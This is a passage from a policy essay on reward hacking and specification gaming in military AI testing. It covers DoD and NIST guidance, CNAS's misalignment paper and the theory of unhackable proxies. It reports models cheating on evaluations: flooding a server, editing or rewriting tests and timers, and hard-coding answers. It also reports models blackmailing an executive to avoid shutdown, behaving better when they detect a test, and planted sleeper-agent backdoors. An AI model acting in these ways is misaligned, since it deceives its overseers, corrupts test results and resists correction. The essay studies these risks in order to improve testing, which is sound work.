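Limits on what a system may do work even against loopholes that nobody has thought of. The network defender that Scharre and Horowitz imagined in 2018 could score best by disconnecting every computer it guards. If it guards 1,000 and may disconnect only five without a person's approval, at least 995 stay connected, whatever its objective rewards. Engineers can enforce such a limit with runtime assurance, in which a simpler, more trusted program monitors the learning system and takes over when it leaves its permitted range. Both of the department's 2025 guidebooks cover the technique.

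The limit also applies when the system is right. If malware really has infected 200 computers, the defender must stop at five and wait for someone to answer the phone. A commander who finds this too slow will want to raise the limit, but every increase raises the damage a bad objective can do.

Testers and operators continue to monitor systems after fielding. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing procedures, directs test organizations to support automatic alerts and ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, mentions self-driving systems that selectively record data when the software and the driver disagree. A similar recorder on the boat would have flagged its first turn into the lagoon, because most human players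 would have steered for the finish.

The committee behind that study also agreed with Pentagon testers that any substantial update to a safety-critical system should be operationally tested before it reaches the field. Such testing would help with a system that starts gaming its objective only after an upgrade. But the committee cautioned that many commercial tools for monitoring and retraining are designed for constant, high-bandwidth connections, which forward units may not have during a conflict.

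None of these steps has to be perfect. In discussing failures of self-driving cars, the Department of Defense compares layers of defense to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a hazard gets through only when the holes line up. As an invented example, suppose each of the five steps misses one fault in five, independently of the others. Only about one fault in 3,000 (0.2⁵) would then get past all five.

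### Reward hacking in the test guidance

Testers' instructions partly determine whether they would look specifically for gaming. Military testing has two main parts. Developmental testing helps engineers improve a design and checks it against technical specifications. Operational testing assesses whether ordinary users can accomplish a mission with the system under realistic conditions.

Developmental testers have the clearest instructions. The Defense Department's February 2025 guidebook for AI-enabled systems calls detecting and diagnosing "reward hacking" a key function of testing for models that learn by reinforcement. It explains the term with an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process, which can lead to sloppy work and returned forms. It advises testers to find out early how susceptible a design is, and to explore changes that make the training reward better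 reflect the other things the system has to do well.

The form-counting office is a good example of a proxy objective, and readers can follow it without knowing machine learning. The passage therefore combines the cause from the proxy explanation with the remedy from the bug explanation, which is early testing and better design. It includes no forecast of whether more capable systems will game their rewards more. The department planned to discuss reinforcement learning more fully in later editions.

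Operational testers have less guidance. *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect in December 2024 and, as issued, "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types". The Department of Defense intended to extend it once test procedures for these methods matured. A search of the manual finds no mention of "reward hacking", "specification gaming" or stock examples such as the boat and Tetris. The manual excludes the kind of learning that produced the boat, so these omissions aren't evidence of any view about gaming. The exclusion matters more, because the guidebook for developmental testers gives automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare as applications of reinforcement learning, and the operational manual has no procedures for testing such systems.

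Neither "reward hacking" nor "specification gaming" appears in the executive summary or table of contents of the September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. The terms are also absent from the National Academies study's sections on the history of Air Force testing and on test policy, and from the executive summary of CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), Wallin's report on military testing. Test engineers may well handle the problem under other names, such as poor requirements or invalid models, so the absence of these terms is not evidence of an opinion about it.

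The summary of the CNAS report, for example, recommends that program offices keep revising their performance measures with testers and operators, because technical measures may not track how well a system performs in operations. This is the proxy problem in engineering terms, but without an optimizer that widens the gap between the measures and operational performance.

CNAS also wants the department to give developers and testers common, validated simulation tools so that each program doesn't build its own. More people would then examine each simulator, and a fix would benefit every program. But any system trained in a shared simulator could exploit an error that everyone missed, and testers using the same simulator would have no second one to compare it with.

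### Testing against the clock

Engineering and testing take time and people. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. The secretary wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk for the department than "imperfect alignment".

The strategy doesn't define "imperfect alignment". An AI researcher would probably take the phrase to include gaming, but elsewhere the strategy uses "aligned" to mean consistent with the administration's policy. The phrase may therefore refer to something looser, such as offices or plans that don't fully agree, so it isn't firm evidence of a position on reward hacking.

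In the strategy, the Department of War says it wants to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes test and evaluation and certification. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing rules are among the blockers, though the word could also refer to obstacles that delay testing. A new board can waive requirements that aren't set by law. The department also wants the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. These are largely generative models, another kind of AI that the operational test manual excluded.

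The office that issued the manual has also shrunk. An order described by Jones (2025) cut its civilian staff from 118 to 30 and ended its existing contractor support. Neither the order nor the strategy shows that any particular system has gone untested. The strategy also calls for continuous field experiments with feedback "within days not years", which could catch some failures sooner than a formal test would. But field experiments happen after operators already have the system, so they replace the early steps in the engineers' plan with the last one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had warned at the launch of the CNAS report that competition with rivals could lead the military to test too little.

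The strategy also creates its own proxies. Future funding for AI projects is to depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact, and the lead projects must report how fast they deploy. Usage and speed are far easier to count than impact, a difficulty shared by the office that rewarded its workers for processing forms.

### A test is also a score

Even with plenty of time and staff, engineers would still face their main difficulty. A test produces a score, and a developer who keeps changing a system until it passes is optimizing that score. Under the 2024 manual, testing may include repeating the training phase until the model reaches its required performance. This is sensible engineering, but it is also a search for a model that passes the test.

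Suppose each faulty version of a system has a 5 percent chance of passing a test for the wrong reason. If a contractor builds 20 different faulty versions and submits whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a contractor who sees 19 failures and then a success can reasonably conclude that the last changes worked.

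The figure of one missed fault in 3,000 depends on the five steps failing independently. In an ordinary accident, a fault gets past every step by chance, but a process that discards every version that fails a check will keep any version whose faults pass every check. The steps may also use the same mistaken definition of success. If that happens in one case out of ten, at least one fault in ten gets through, however many steps there are.

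The department partly addresses this problem by requiring, in its manual, an independent set of test data that testers withhold from developers and expand over time. A version that passed the first test by luck will probably fail on fresh data, but one that exploits a flaw in the measure will pass again because the flaw is still there. If testers gave the boat a hundred new courses with lagoons and graded it on points, it could circle in every lagoon and score highly. Testers would also have to withhold a different measure. Operational testing can supply one, mission success, but only if testers don't fall back on the numbers that the developers used in training.

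The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has found this problem in its own tests. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives AI models software tools and a task, such as repairing a bug, and a program grades the result. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report what CAISI found when it searched its old test records for what they call cheating, meaning solutions that earned credit without demonstrating the skill under test. NIST's *Background* to the findings explains that the word depends on what the evaluator wanted to measure, not on whether a model understood that it was breaking a rule.

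In one set of tasks, a model must break into a server by using a particular known vulnerability. To save labor, the grader checks only for the exploit's effect, which in one task was that the server stopped responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o sent the server an endless stream of random data until it went down, and the grader recorded a success. A military cyber unit that relied on this result would believe that the model could exploit the vulnerability, though the model had only flooded the server with data.

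In at least 4.8 percent of the records for that set, a model succeeded by cheating. For two other sets of tasks, the figure was about 0.3 percent each. These rates are low, but they cover models from 2025 and earlier, and they are minimums because CAISI's search could have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. On one set of programming tasks, several models edited the tests that would grade them, but this didn't help because the grading system restored the original tests first.

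These records can support both explanations. Particular server tasks had specific loopholes, which can be closed. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, ddkang's account of a revised version of the tasks, reports that two major fixes effectively prevented agents from cheating. Yet according to CAISI, several different models exploited the same loopholes. Nobody had trained them on this grader the way OpenAI trained the boat on the game's score. A goal, flexible tools and some skill at solving problems were enough for them to cheat.

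CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that test engineers block the system's access to the files used to grade it, remove leaked answers and add checks hidden from the system. If a model can see one set of tests for a programming task, a hidden set with different values can catch a program that only stores the right answers.

They can also state the rules and enforce them. CAISI's old instructions for the server tasks didn't require the model to use the specified vulnerability. The new ones do, and they warn that crashing the server in some other way will count as a failure. The old instructions were also too strict in forbidding the model to look up any additional information, since human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. A model can still ignore a written rule, so CAISI recommends checking the records for violations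 and failing those attempts.

Closing loopholes can make a test less realistic. CAISI decided to run its programming tests without internet access, which prevents models from looking up the published fix, but programmers normally have internet access at work. For cybersecurity tasks, it compromised by allowing software installation and access to a list of approved sites. A defense tester would face the same choice with a planning system. Cutting off the system's data feeds makes the result easier to interpret but less informative about how the system will behave in use.

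The most promising answer is to examine how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool in which several AI models read each record and rate their confidence, from 1 to 10, that it contains cheating. CAISI built the tool because it had far too many records for people to read. People then checked the successful cases that the tool flagged. A tester could find the boat this way even if the test measured only its score, because a record of the race would show it hitting the same three targets over and over.

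Such reviewers produce a score too. If developers train a system until the reviewers stop complaining, they may get a system that no longer cheats, or one whose cheating the reviewers can't recognize. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the reviewers out of training and changing them from time to time. These precautions are harder to combine with the advice, common to the department's guidebooks and CNAS, to bring testers in early. Testers who work with developers from the start can catch a bad requirement while it is easy to change, but they also teach the developers what to expect in the final test. A reasonable compromise is to share the requirements early and keep the scenarios and some of the measures secret.

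NIST expects cheating to become a larger threat to testing if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. It cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI told them how each task was supposed to be solved. This is easy for a software bug that somebody has already fixed, because the correct repair is on file. There is no correct answer on file for a military campaign plan. When a planning program proposes something that no staff officer would have thought of, the reviewers have to work out for themselves whether the plan is good or just games the program's objective.

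## The case that gaming differs from ordinary unreliability

In the CNAS working paper *Off Target* (March 2026), Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu argue to national security readers that a system with the wrong objective needs different handling from one that is merely unreliable. They disagree with engineers who trust in testing and treat gaming as one more kind of fault, harder to catch than most. Paul Scharre, co-author of the 2018 primer, gave feedback on the paper.

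They discuss misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than the intended objective, and they count specification gaming as one form of it. If that classification is right, what CNAS says about misalignment should also apply to the older cases.

### The Patriot's clock and the robot arm

CNAS begins with a software failure unrelated to objectives. In 1991, an error in the timing software of a Patriot missile battery kept it from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Such an error can be tiny. A clock that runs slow by one part in a million falls about a third of a second behind after 100 hours, and a missile flying at 1,700 meters a second covers about 600 meters in that time.

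Everyone involved wanted the battery to hit the Scud. Once an engineer had corrected the timing, the battery had no search process that would have made it miss in another way.

According to CNAS, accidents like this one drove decades of investment in testing, which works reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace its rules. They can't do the same with a neural network, whose behavior comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers.

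How readable a program is doesn't determine whether it has the right objective. Eurisko's rules were readable, yet one of them reached the top score by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries. The program that drove the boat was much harder to read, but anyone who knew how the game awarded points could see why it circled. A neural network can also fail when its objective is fine, for example because it had too little training.

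CNAS illustrates gaming with the simulated arm that hovered in front of an object until the people judging it thought it had a grip. It accurately describes the example and identifies what training had rewarded as "the appearance of grasping". In 2021, Rudner and Toner gave policymakers the examples of the boat, a tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents' software, and simulated robots that wiggled up walls. CNAS uses none of these. A reader could dismiss the wall-climbing robots as a simulator problem for an engineer to fix, but the arm's simulator worked.

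CNAS claims that misalignment differs from unreliability in three ways: a more capable system can produce worse outcomes, the fault can stay hidden during development, and the errors are more likely to compound. Neither the arm example nor the boat example supports all three claims.

### When more capability makes things worse

If a system is just not good enough at its job, improving it helps. CNAS gives the counterexample of a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets, so improving it may only make it better at finding them.

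The boat fits this claim well. Under the invented scoring used earlier, circling for 300 seconds scores more than finishing the race once the boat can complete a turn in less than 18 seconds. A slower boat does best by racing until it improves past that point, when it does best by abandoning the race. This damage happens only once, because a boat that already circles isn't finishing the race and can get better at circling without doing any worse in it.

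The example of the arm may support the opposite conclusion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the judges approve 95 percent of real grasps and 90 percent of clips in which the arm hovers in the right place. An arm that drops the object half the time wins approval on about 48 percent of its attempts to grasp, so training favors hovering. An arm that never drops the object wins approval on 95 percent of its attempts, so training should favor grasping, and greater skill would have fixed the problem. If the judges can't tell the two apart at all, training doesn't favor a real grasp over hovering, and hovering is easier to learn.

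The effect of capability therefore depends on which behavior scores highest. For the boat in the lagoon, that was a behavior nobody wanted, but for the arm it could well have been the one the researchers wanted, only harder to learn. CNAS is right to say only that capability "might" worsen outcomes, but the boat would have been a better example.

CNAS also reports a mixed record for language models. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved on earlier models but were unusually prone to reward hacking. Later models from both companies were even more capable and misbehaved less. Developers were also changing their training methods during this period, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability.

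### When the fault stays hidden

According to CNAS, a misaligned system may pass its tests because "its wrong objective happens to produce correct-looking behavior" under test conditions. The boat is a poor example of this because it went wrong in the same game it trained in, and a tester who watched it for a few minutes instead of checking only the score would have seen the problem.

The arm is a better example. The people watching it approved. Any further test through the same camera would have led to more approval, but a second camera or a touch sensor in the gripper would have exposed the trick at once.

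Tests can also miss ordinary faults, such as the Patriot's clock error. By the round figures above, the clock is off by about 0.03 seconds after an eight-hour trial, which shifts the missile's expected position by about 50 meters. Testers might well accept that. The difference is that a longer trial makes the clock error larger and easier to see, while testers would learn nothing new about the arm from a thousand more clips from the same camera.

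### When errors add up

CNAS also claims that an unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, while a misaligned one may keep pursuing the wrong objective and is more likely to resist correction. For example, an imperfect logistics program wastes some supplies, but CNAS warns that a misaligned one could leave a force with systematic weaknesses.

If a program misjudges each day's fuel order by 10 barrels, too high as often as too low, its errors mostly cancel, and after 100 days the total is typically off by about 100 barrels. A program that scores well by keeping storage costs down might instead order 10 barrels too few every day, which would leave the force 1,000 barrels short after 100 days.

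However, ordinary malfunctions can also produce consistent errors. The Patriot's clock drifted further in the same direction the longer the battery ran. The boat was persistent, but its hundredth turn around the lagoon did no more harm than its first. OpenAI could stop the boat or the arm program at any time, and neither had any way to resist. CNAS has to turn to language models for evidence of resistance.

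### The agent that went right instead of getting the coin

CNAS describes a second route to misalignment, goal misgeneralization, in which the objective may be correct but the system learns a different one. In its example, an agent learns to get through obstacle courses to reach a coin, which is always at the far right of the level during training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignores it and runs to the right-hand edge.

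The designers rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was what they wanted, but the training levels didn't separate seeking the coin from going right. If a coin is worth 10 points and sits at the far right of all 1,000 levels, an agent that goes right and an agent that seeks the coin both earn 10,000 points. Training only pushes the score up, so it favors neither. If the designers move the coin in 20 of those levels, an agent that goes right and misses every moved coin earns 9,800 points, so training slightly favors seeking the coin.

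Knox and colleagues proposed checking for loopholes by comparing the rewards for a bad run and a similar good one. That check would reveal no loophole here, because in a level with a moved coin, running past the coin scores 0 and taking it scores 10, as the designers intended.

This agent is the best support CNAS has for the claim that a fault can stay hidden. Its training scores would have been perfect, with no odd behavior to notice, and the mistake appeared only when conditions changed. But the agent was not gaming its objective. The proxy explanation applies when a system optimizes hard for an imperfect objective, and this objective was fine. An engineer who favors the bug explanation could reasonably say that the training levels were faulty and that somebody should have moved the coin around.

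CNAS misses the difference in its own military example, which says that goal misgeneralization might appear in systems that developers train for tactical success "without regard for strategic stability or escalation risks". If the training objective was tactical success, it left out escalation, and a system that escalated would still be doing what it was trained to do. The example would match the coin agent if the developers penalized escalation but trained the system only in exercises where the enemy always backed down. The system could then learn that attacking is safe, even though its objective correctly penalized escalation.

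*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), another security paper published a month earlier, includes goal misgeneralization but has no heading for gaming. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats, and names seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI system, including scheming, deception and efforts to avoid shutdown. It defines goal misgeneralization as a system skillfully pursuing an objective that nobody intended, doing well in training, and then failing or doing damage in new situations.

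The boat doesn't count under that definition, because it failed in training. Their evidence still includes gaming, such as systems that optimize for finishing code while failing at security. They also describe a 2025 Senate bill whose definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that pursues goals other than those its designers intended, which, read literally, covers the boat.

### From the arm to language models

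CNAS says the arm and the coin agent were not knowingly deceptive, because they were unaware of the true objective or even of what deception is. But large language models learn from huge amounts of human writing about goals, strategy and lying, so CNAS considers them capable of recognizing a mismatch between what they pursue and what people want, and of concealing it.

The example of the arm is relevant to language models because companies have changed how they train them. Until about late 2024, a model's abilities came mainly from learning to predict the next word in a large body of text, and skill at a task such as coding was a by-product. Since then, a growing share of progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for solving a math problem or completing a programming task. Much as with the boat, this training strengthens whatever earned the reward,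 including shortcuts.

Some of CNAS's examples follow directly from this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally changed the tests for a coding task so that it appeared to have succeeded, even when instructed not to. Passing tests was a proxy for working code, just as the judges' approval was a proxy for a successful grasp.

Other examples are less directly related to gaming. In June 2025, Anthropic's researchers placed leading models in simulated companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the models learned that an executive was having an affair, and they regularly blackmailed the executive to keep the company from shutting them down. Nothing in CNAS's account suggests that blackmail earned the models a higher score, so this is misalignment in the broad sense but not an example of gaming. A reader who has just read the arm and coin examples could easily assume that one mechanism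 produced all three.

CNAS links gaming to the blackmail by citing another Anthropic experiment, in which models that learned to exploit their rewards in one setting became more inclined to deception and sabotage in others. The experiment shows that gaming can lead to worse behavior, but not that the blackmail began that way. CNAS also attributes the blackmail partly to stories in the training data about AI systems turning on people.

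The CNAS paper's caveats are fair. It reports the criticism that the blackmail scenarios were unrealistic, and Anthropic's admission that a model would be unlikely to meet so many cues at once in normal use. It also notes that the misbehavior seen in deployed systems had so far been milder than in experiments. CNAS still counts bad behavior in a contrived scenario as a failure, because it limits what a developer can promise about less contrived ones. That standard is reasonable for a buyer who wants a guarantee, though it doesn't measure how likely the behavior is.

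CNAS's evidence that faults can stay hidden is much stronger for language models than for the arm. On some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. By contrast, the Patriot's clock would have run slow whether or not anyone was testing it. If a system behaves better when it detects a test, its test results don't show how it will behave in use, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

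Anthropic also trained "sleeper agent" models, which behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared. They passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. The result is evidence that such faults are hard to find and remove, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates them, because the researchers planted the behavior.

### Advice to people who buy and test

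CNAS wants the government to treat alignment as "a distinct challenge in acquisition, testing and evaluation, and deployment", related to general reliability but separate from it. The defense authorization act for 2026 already requires the Department of Defense to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and CNAS hopes to influence how the department does so.

Some of the recommendations would make little sense for a merely unreliable system. One is that agencies should run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators, whereas nobody would test a Patriot battery by assuming that it was trying to miss. In these exercises, a red team (testers who play the adversary) would get whatever access the model has, such as email or a code repository, and look for ways to do harm without setting off an alarm.

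A warning about reasoning records shows that a buyer's own test can become a flawed proxy, like the points in CoastRunners. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and monitors sometimes find plans to cheat in those steps. If an agency rejected any model whose records contained such plans, developers would have a reason to train the plans out of the records. That might leave the cheating in place and remove the best way of spotting it.

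CNAS also suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's. That should help if their faults differ. But CAISI found several models exploiting the same loopholes, and two models that learned from similar rewards might overlook the same trick.

The department's lexicon defines alignment as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values". An official who works from that definition might ask a model about its values but never compare what a planning program's score measures with what the commander wants. CNAS prefers a narrower definition, in which a system is aligned if it pursues the intended objective.

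Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, recommends many of the same checks without asking for a new category. Its proposals for government testing guidance place reward hacking under the existing principle of model reliability, alongside sabotage and deliberate underperformance. This is practical because an office that already tests for reliability needs no new mandate. But testers may use their existing reliability methods, such as running the system more often and counting failures, which would have missed the arm's gaming.

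### What officials could read in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, more than two years before CNAS's paper, the company Gladstone AI submitted a survey of AI risks to the State Department, which paid for the work with a grant. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023) includes the arm, the boat and the coin agent, and sorts them much as CNAS later did. It uses the arm and the boat to illustrate the problem of finding an objective that is safe to optimize, and the coin agent to illustrate the problem of getting a system to adopt the objective it was given.

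Their version of the proxy explanation is the most sweeping in any of these papers. They write that all training objectives "can and will be 'gamed'" given enough computing power and data. The famous cases can't support a claim about all objectives, because researchers collected them for being surprising. Chess is also a counterexample, because its rules define winning.

On the same pages, Harris and colleagues undermine the argument by saying that the boat smashed into walls and other objects to collect points, and that its approach "exploited an in-game bug". The points came from targets, and the game had no such bug. In the next paragraph they say that every objective used to train leading models more or less "has this problem", but a reader who took "bug" literally would expect the game's makers to fix it and would have no reason to think that other objectives were affected.

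Gladstone's better-known report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), followed in February 2024. It proposes a new agency to license advanced AI, controls on the supply chain for AI chips and other components, and an international treaty regime. The executive summary includes none of the stock cases. It warns that companies could lose control of their systems and refers to the earlier survey for the risks. An official who read only the summary would have learned how serious the authors thought the danger was, but not how a system comes to pursue the wrong goal.

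CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer on AI and catastrophes that Withers wrote with Bill Drexel, doesn't retell the cases in its executive summary or introduction either. The summary lists "Alignment, specification gaming" with robustness and calibration among technical safety challenges, and includes the question of how "technical failures" might escalate risks. This is close to the view Withers argued against two years later, although a summary table has little space for distinctions.

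### Gaming as a routine risk

Some other policy writers explain gaming without the old examples, while others discuss how to manage its effects but don't explain it. *Reward Hacking* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concedes that the problem might seem trivial in video games and uses two language models as its examples instead.

In one case METR, an outside evaluator, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result. In the other, Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a program that could solve a whole category of math problems and tested it on four of them. The model wrote a program that gave the right answers only for those four problems.

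The brief explains the search more clearly than most retellings by comparing training to teaching a dog to sit. The dog tries all sorts of things, and a treat reinforces the whole sequence of movements that came before it, whatever they were. Unlike the 2018 texts, the brief also predicts that a more capable model with more attempts is more likely to find a way to appear successful, and that developers can therefore narrow the loopholes but never fully close them. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports this with an argument about how many situations a model can encounter, and acknowledges that Anthropic had reduced the behavior in its next models.

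The brief's discussion of standards is less convincing. It cites the requirement that makers of medical devices keep the chance of an unsterile item to one in a million, and raises the question of what standard should apply to AI in national infrastructure. A rate like that suits failures that occur more or less at random. Suppose a model never cheats on a million easy tasks and always cheats on ten impossible ones. Its overall rate is about one in 100,000, which sounds low, but a user who has only impossible tasks will see it cheat every time.

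Brian Jackson of RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, starts with the damage AI does. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, an idea he borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson's examples are AI agents that leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code, and he doesn't mention the boat, the arm or the coin agent. The closest he comes to gaming is an endnote about an AI that acts on "what were thought to be clear instructions, or a well-defined utility function" and produces unexpected results.

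Jackson recommends limits on how fast an agent can act, narrow permissions, close monitoring and a way to keep working when the AI fails. Jackson points out that most of these measures work even when no one knows what caused an incident. This is a good argument against overemphasizing CNAS's distinction. A company whose purchasing agent has just ordered thousands of spare parts needs to stop the orders, and it can find out later whether the cause was an ordinary error or a bad objective.

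The cause of a failure matters more after it has happened. If a company caps its purchasing agent at 20 orders an hour, a one-time mistake would leave it with at most a few dozen unwanted parts before somebody notices. But an agent that scores well by never running out of stock could place 20 needless orders every hour without exceeding the cap, or 480 in a day.

It also matters for Jackson's main argument, that a country able to limit the damage from AI accidents can overtake one that developed advanced AI first. In his illustration, the latecomer's losses are 5 percent lower. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader gains 100 a year from AI and loses 96 to accidents, and so nets 4. The latecomer loses 91.2 from the same gain and nets 8.8. If it starts three years behind, it catches up in two and a half years.

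For simplicity, Jackson assumes that neither country's losses change over time. If accidents come from ordinary unreliability, better systems should reduce them, and both countries will do better than the illustration suggests. If many accidents come from systems that exploit their objectives, an upgrade could increase losses faster than gains. An upgrade that raised the leader's gains by 10 percent and its losses by 15 percent would turn its net gain of 4 into a net loss of 0.4.

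## Does repairing the flaw stop the behavior?

Upgrades would be less worrying if engineers could repair a bad objective permanently, as the bug explanation implies they often can. OpenAI's post on the boat isn't enough to establish whether such repairs last, but researchers have since tried repairs on other systems, most of them language models.

A contractor who tells an official that a system is fixed could mean one of three things. Engineers may have closed one exploit, so that the boat stops circling in this lagoon. They may have made a class of exploits rare, so that boats seldom farm points on any course. Or they may have left no exploits at all. The evidence for the first two claims is much stronger than the evidence for the third.

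### Repairing the boat

In the invented figures used earlier, finishing the race earns 1,000 points and circling for 300 seconds earns 3,600. Suppose the designers add a bonus for finishing. To keep the boat from circling first and crossing the line at the last moment, they also award nothing for a finish after 90 seconds, which is just enough time to complete the course.

With a bonus of 1,500, racing is worth 2,500 points, and the boat still earns more by circling in the lagoon. Raising the bonus to 3,000 makes racing worth 4,000, so a boat that can reliably finish will race. But if someone later doubles the time limit to 600 seconds, circling earns 7,200, and further training will favor circling again.

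| Scoring | Racing | Circling for 300 seconds | Circling for 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Bonus of 1,500 | 2,500 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Bonus of 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| No bonus, but targets never reappear | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |

The bonus of 3,000 works only if the time limit is under about 333 seconds, which is how long it takes to earn 4,000 points in the lagoon. Someone who changes the limit may not know that the bonus depends on it.

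Depending on the boat's skill, the bonus might not stop it from circling. If the boat learned to complete a turn in 4 seconds instead of 5, and the targets reappeared fast enough, it would earn 4,500 points in 300 seconds and could go back to circling. A boat that finishes only 80 percent of its races and earns nothing from the rest might never stop circling, because racing would earn it 3,200 points on average, which is still less than it gets by circling.

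Stopping the targets from reappearing is a more reliable repair than the bonus. The boat can then earn the lagoon's 60 points only once, however long the episode lasts and however well it steers. An engineer who favors the bug explanation could fairly say that this change removes the reward for looping, while the bonus only makes finishing worth more. But OpenAI's researchers were training on a game that somebody else had made, so they might not have been able to change its targets. The repaired score would also still count targets instead of progress, so it would not ensure that the boat behaved as intended on the rest of the course.

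### What it would take to rule gaming out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimize no matter what path training takes. They compared policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J₁ be a policy's average total reward under the true objective and J₂ its average total under the proxy. The two objectives are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

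J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The proxy gives π a higher score than π′, although π′ has the higher true score. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy score can never lower the true score.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never puts two choices in the wrong order, so it is safe even though it leaves out the kitchen.

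This works only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If robots can also act at random, one that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 under the two-room proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen gets 0. The owner would prefer the robot that cleans the kitchen, because its work is really worth 1 and the other robot's is worth 0.5 on average.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or when one of the two objectives gives every policy the same score. This holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

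The outlook is better when a system can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight combinations of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a list always allows at least one unhackable proxy that is more than a copy of the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a small condition that the proof had assumed without stating.

By this definition, the boat race with the 3,000-point bonus is still hackable. A boat that circles scores higher than one that finishes 80 percent of its races, though the designers would prefer the second. The repair corrected the ranking of one important pair of behaviors but not of others.

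The theorem establishes that a misleading pair of policies exists, but training may never come across that pair. Skalse and colleagues wrote that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" and called their definition arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because a robot that solved climate change would score badly on dishes, but nobody expects a robot to do this while learning to wash them. The researchers also cited an earlier result that, for any desired behavior, a designer can in principle write a reward under which that behavior scores highest. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out repairs that work in practice, but it does mean that a designer who trains a flexible system on a simplified objective usually can't prove that the objective is safe at every stage of training.

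*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a looser standard. It starts from a base policy, such as the way people already do a task, and requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward for the things that policy does. It defines hacking as the case where the policy with the best proxy score does worse on the true objective than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards its method repairs meet this standard. If ordinary players supplied the base policy for CoastRunners, such a guarantee would mean that the best-scoring boat races at least as well as they do. The boat could not circle endlessly, though it might still pick up some needless points on the way.

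The same problem arises for simulators, such as the one that produced the overflowing number in Feldt's aircraft brake example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real world would rank them the other way. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the range of policies is large. Even for a finite list of policies, a safe imperfect simulator doesn't always exist, although a safe proxy does. However, the paper derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead a system can plan before the simulator's errors might mislead it by more than a chosen amount. The boat's bonus has a similar limit, since it works for 300 seconds but fails for 600.

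### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

An early experiment tested whether a flawed reward that looks harmless with a weak agent stays harmless with a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: managing traffic, responding to an epidemic, controlling a patient's blood sugar and playing an Atari game. They then varied the agents' abilities, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks.

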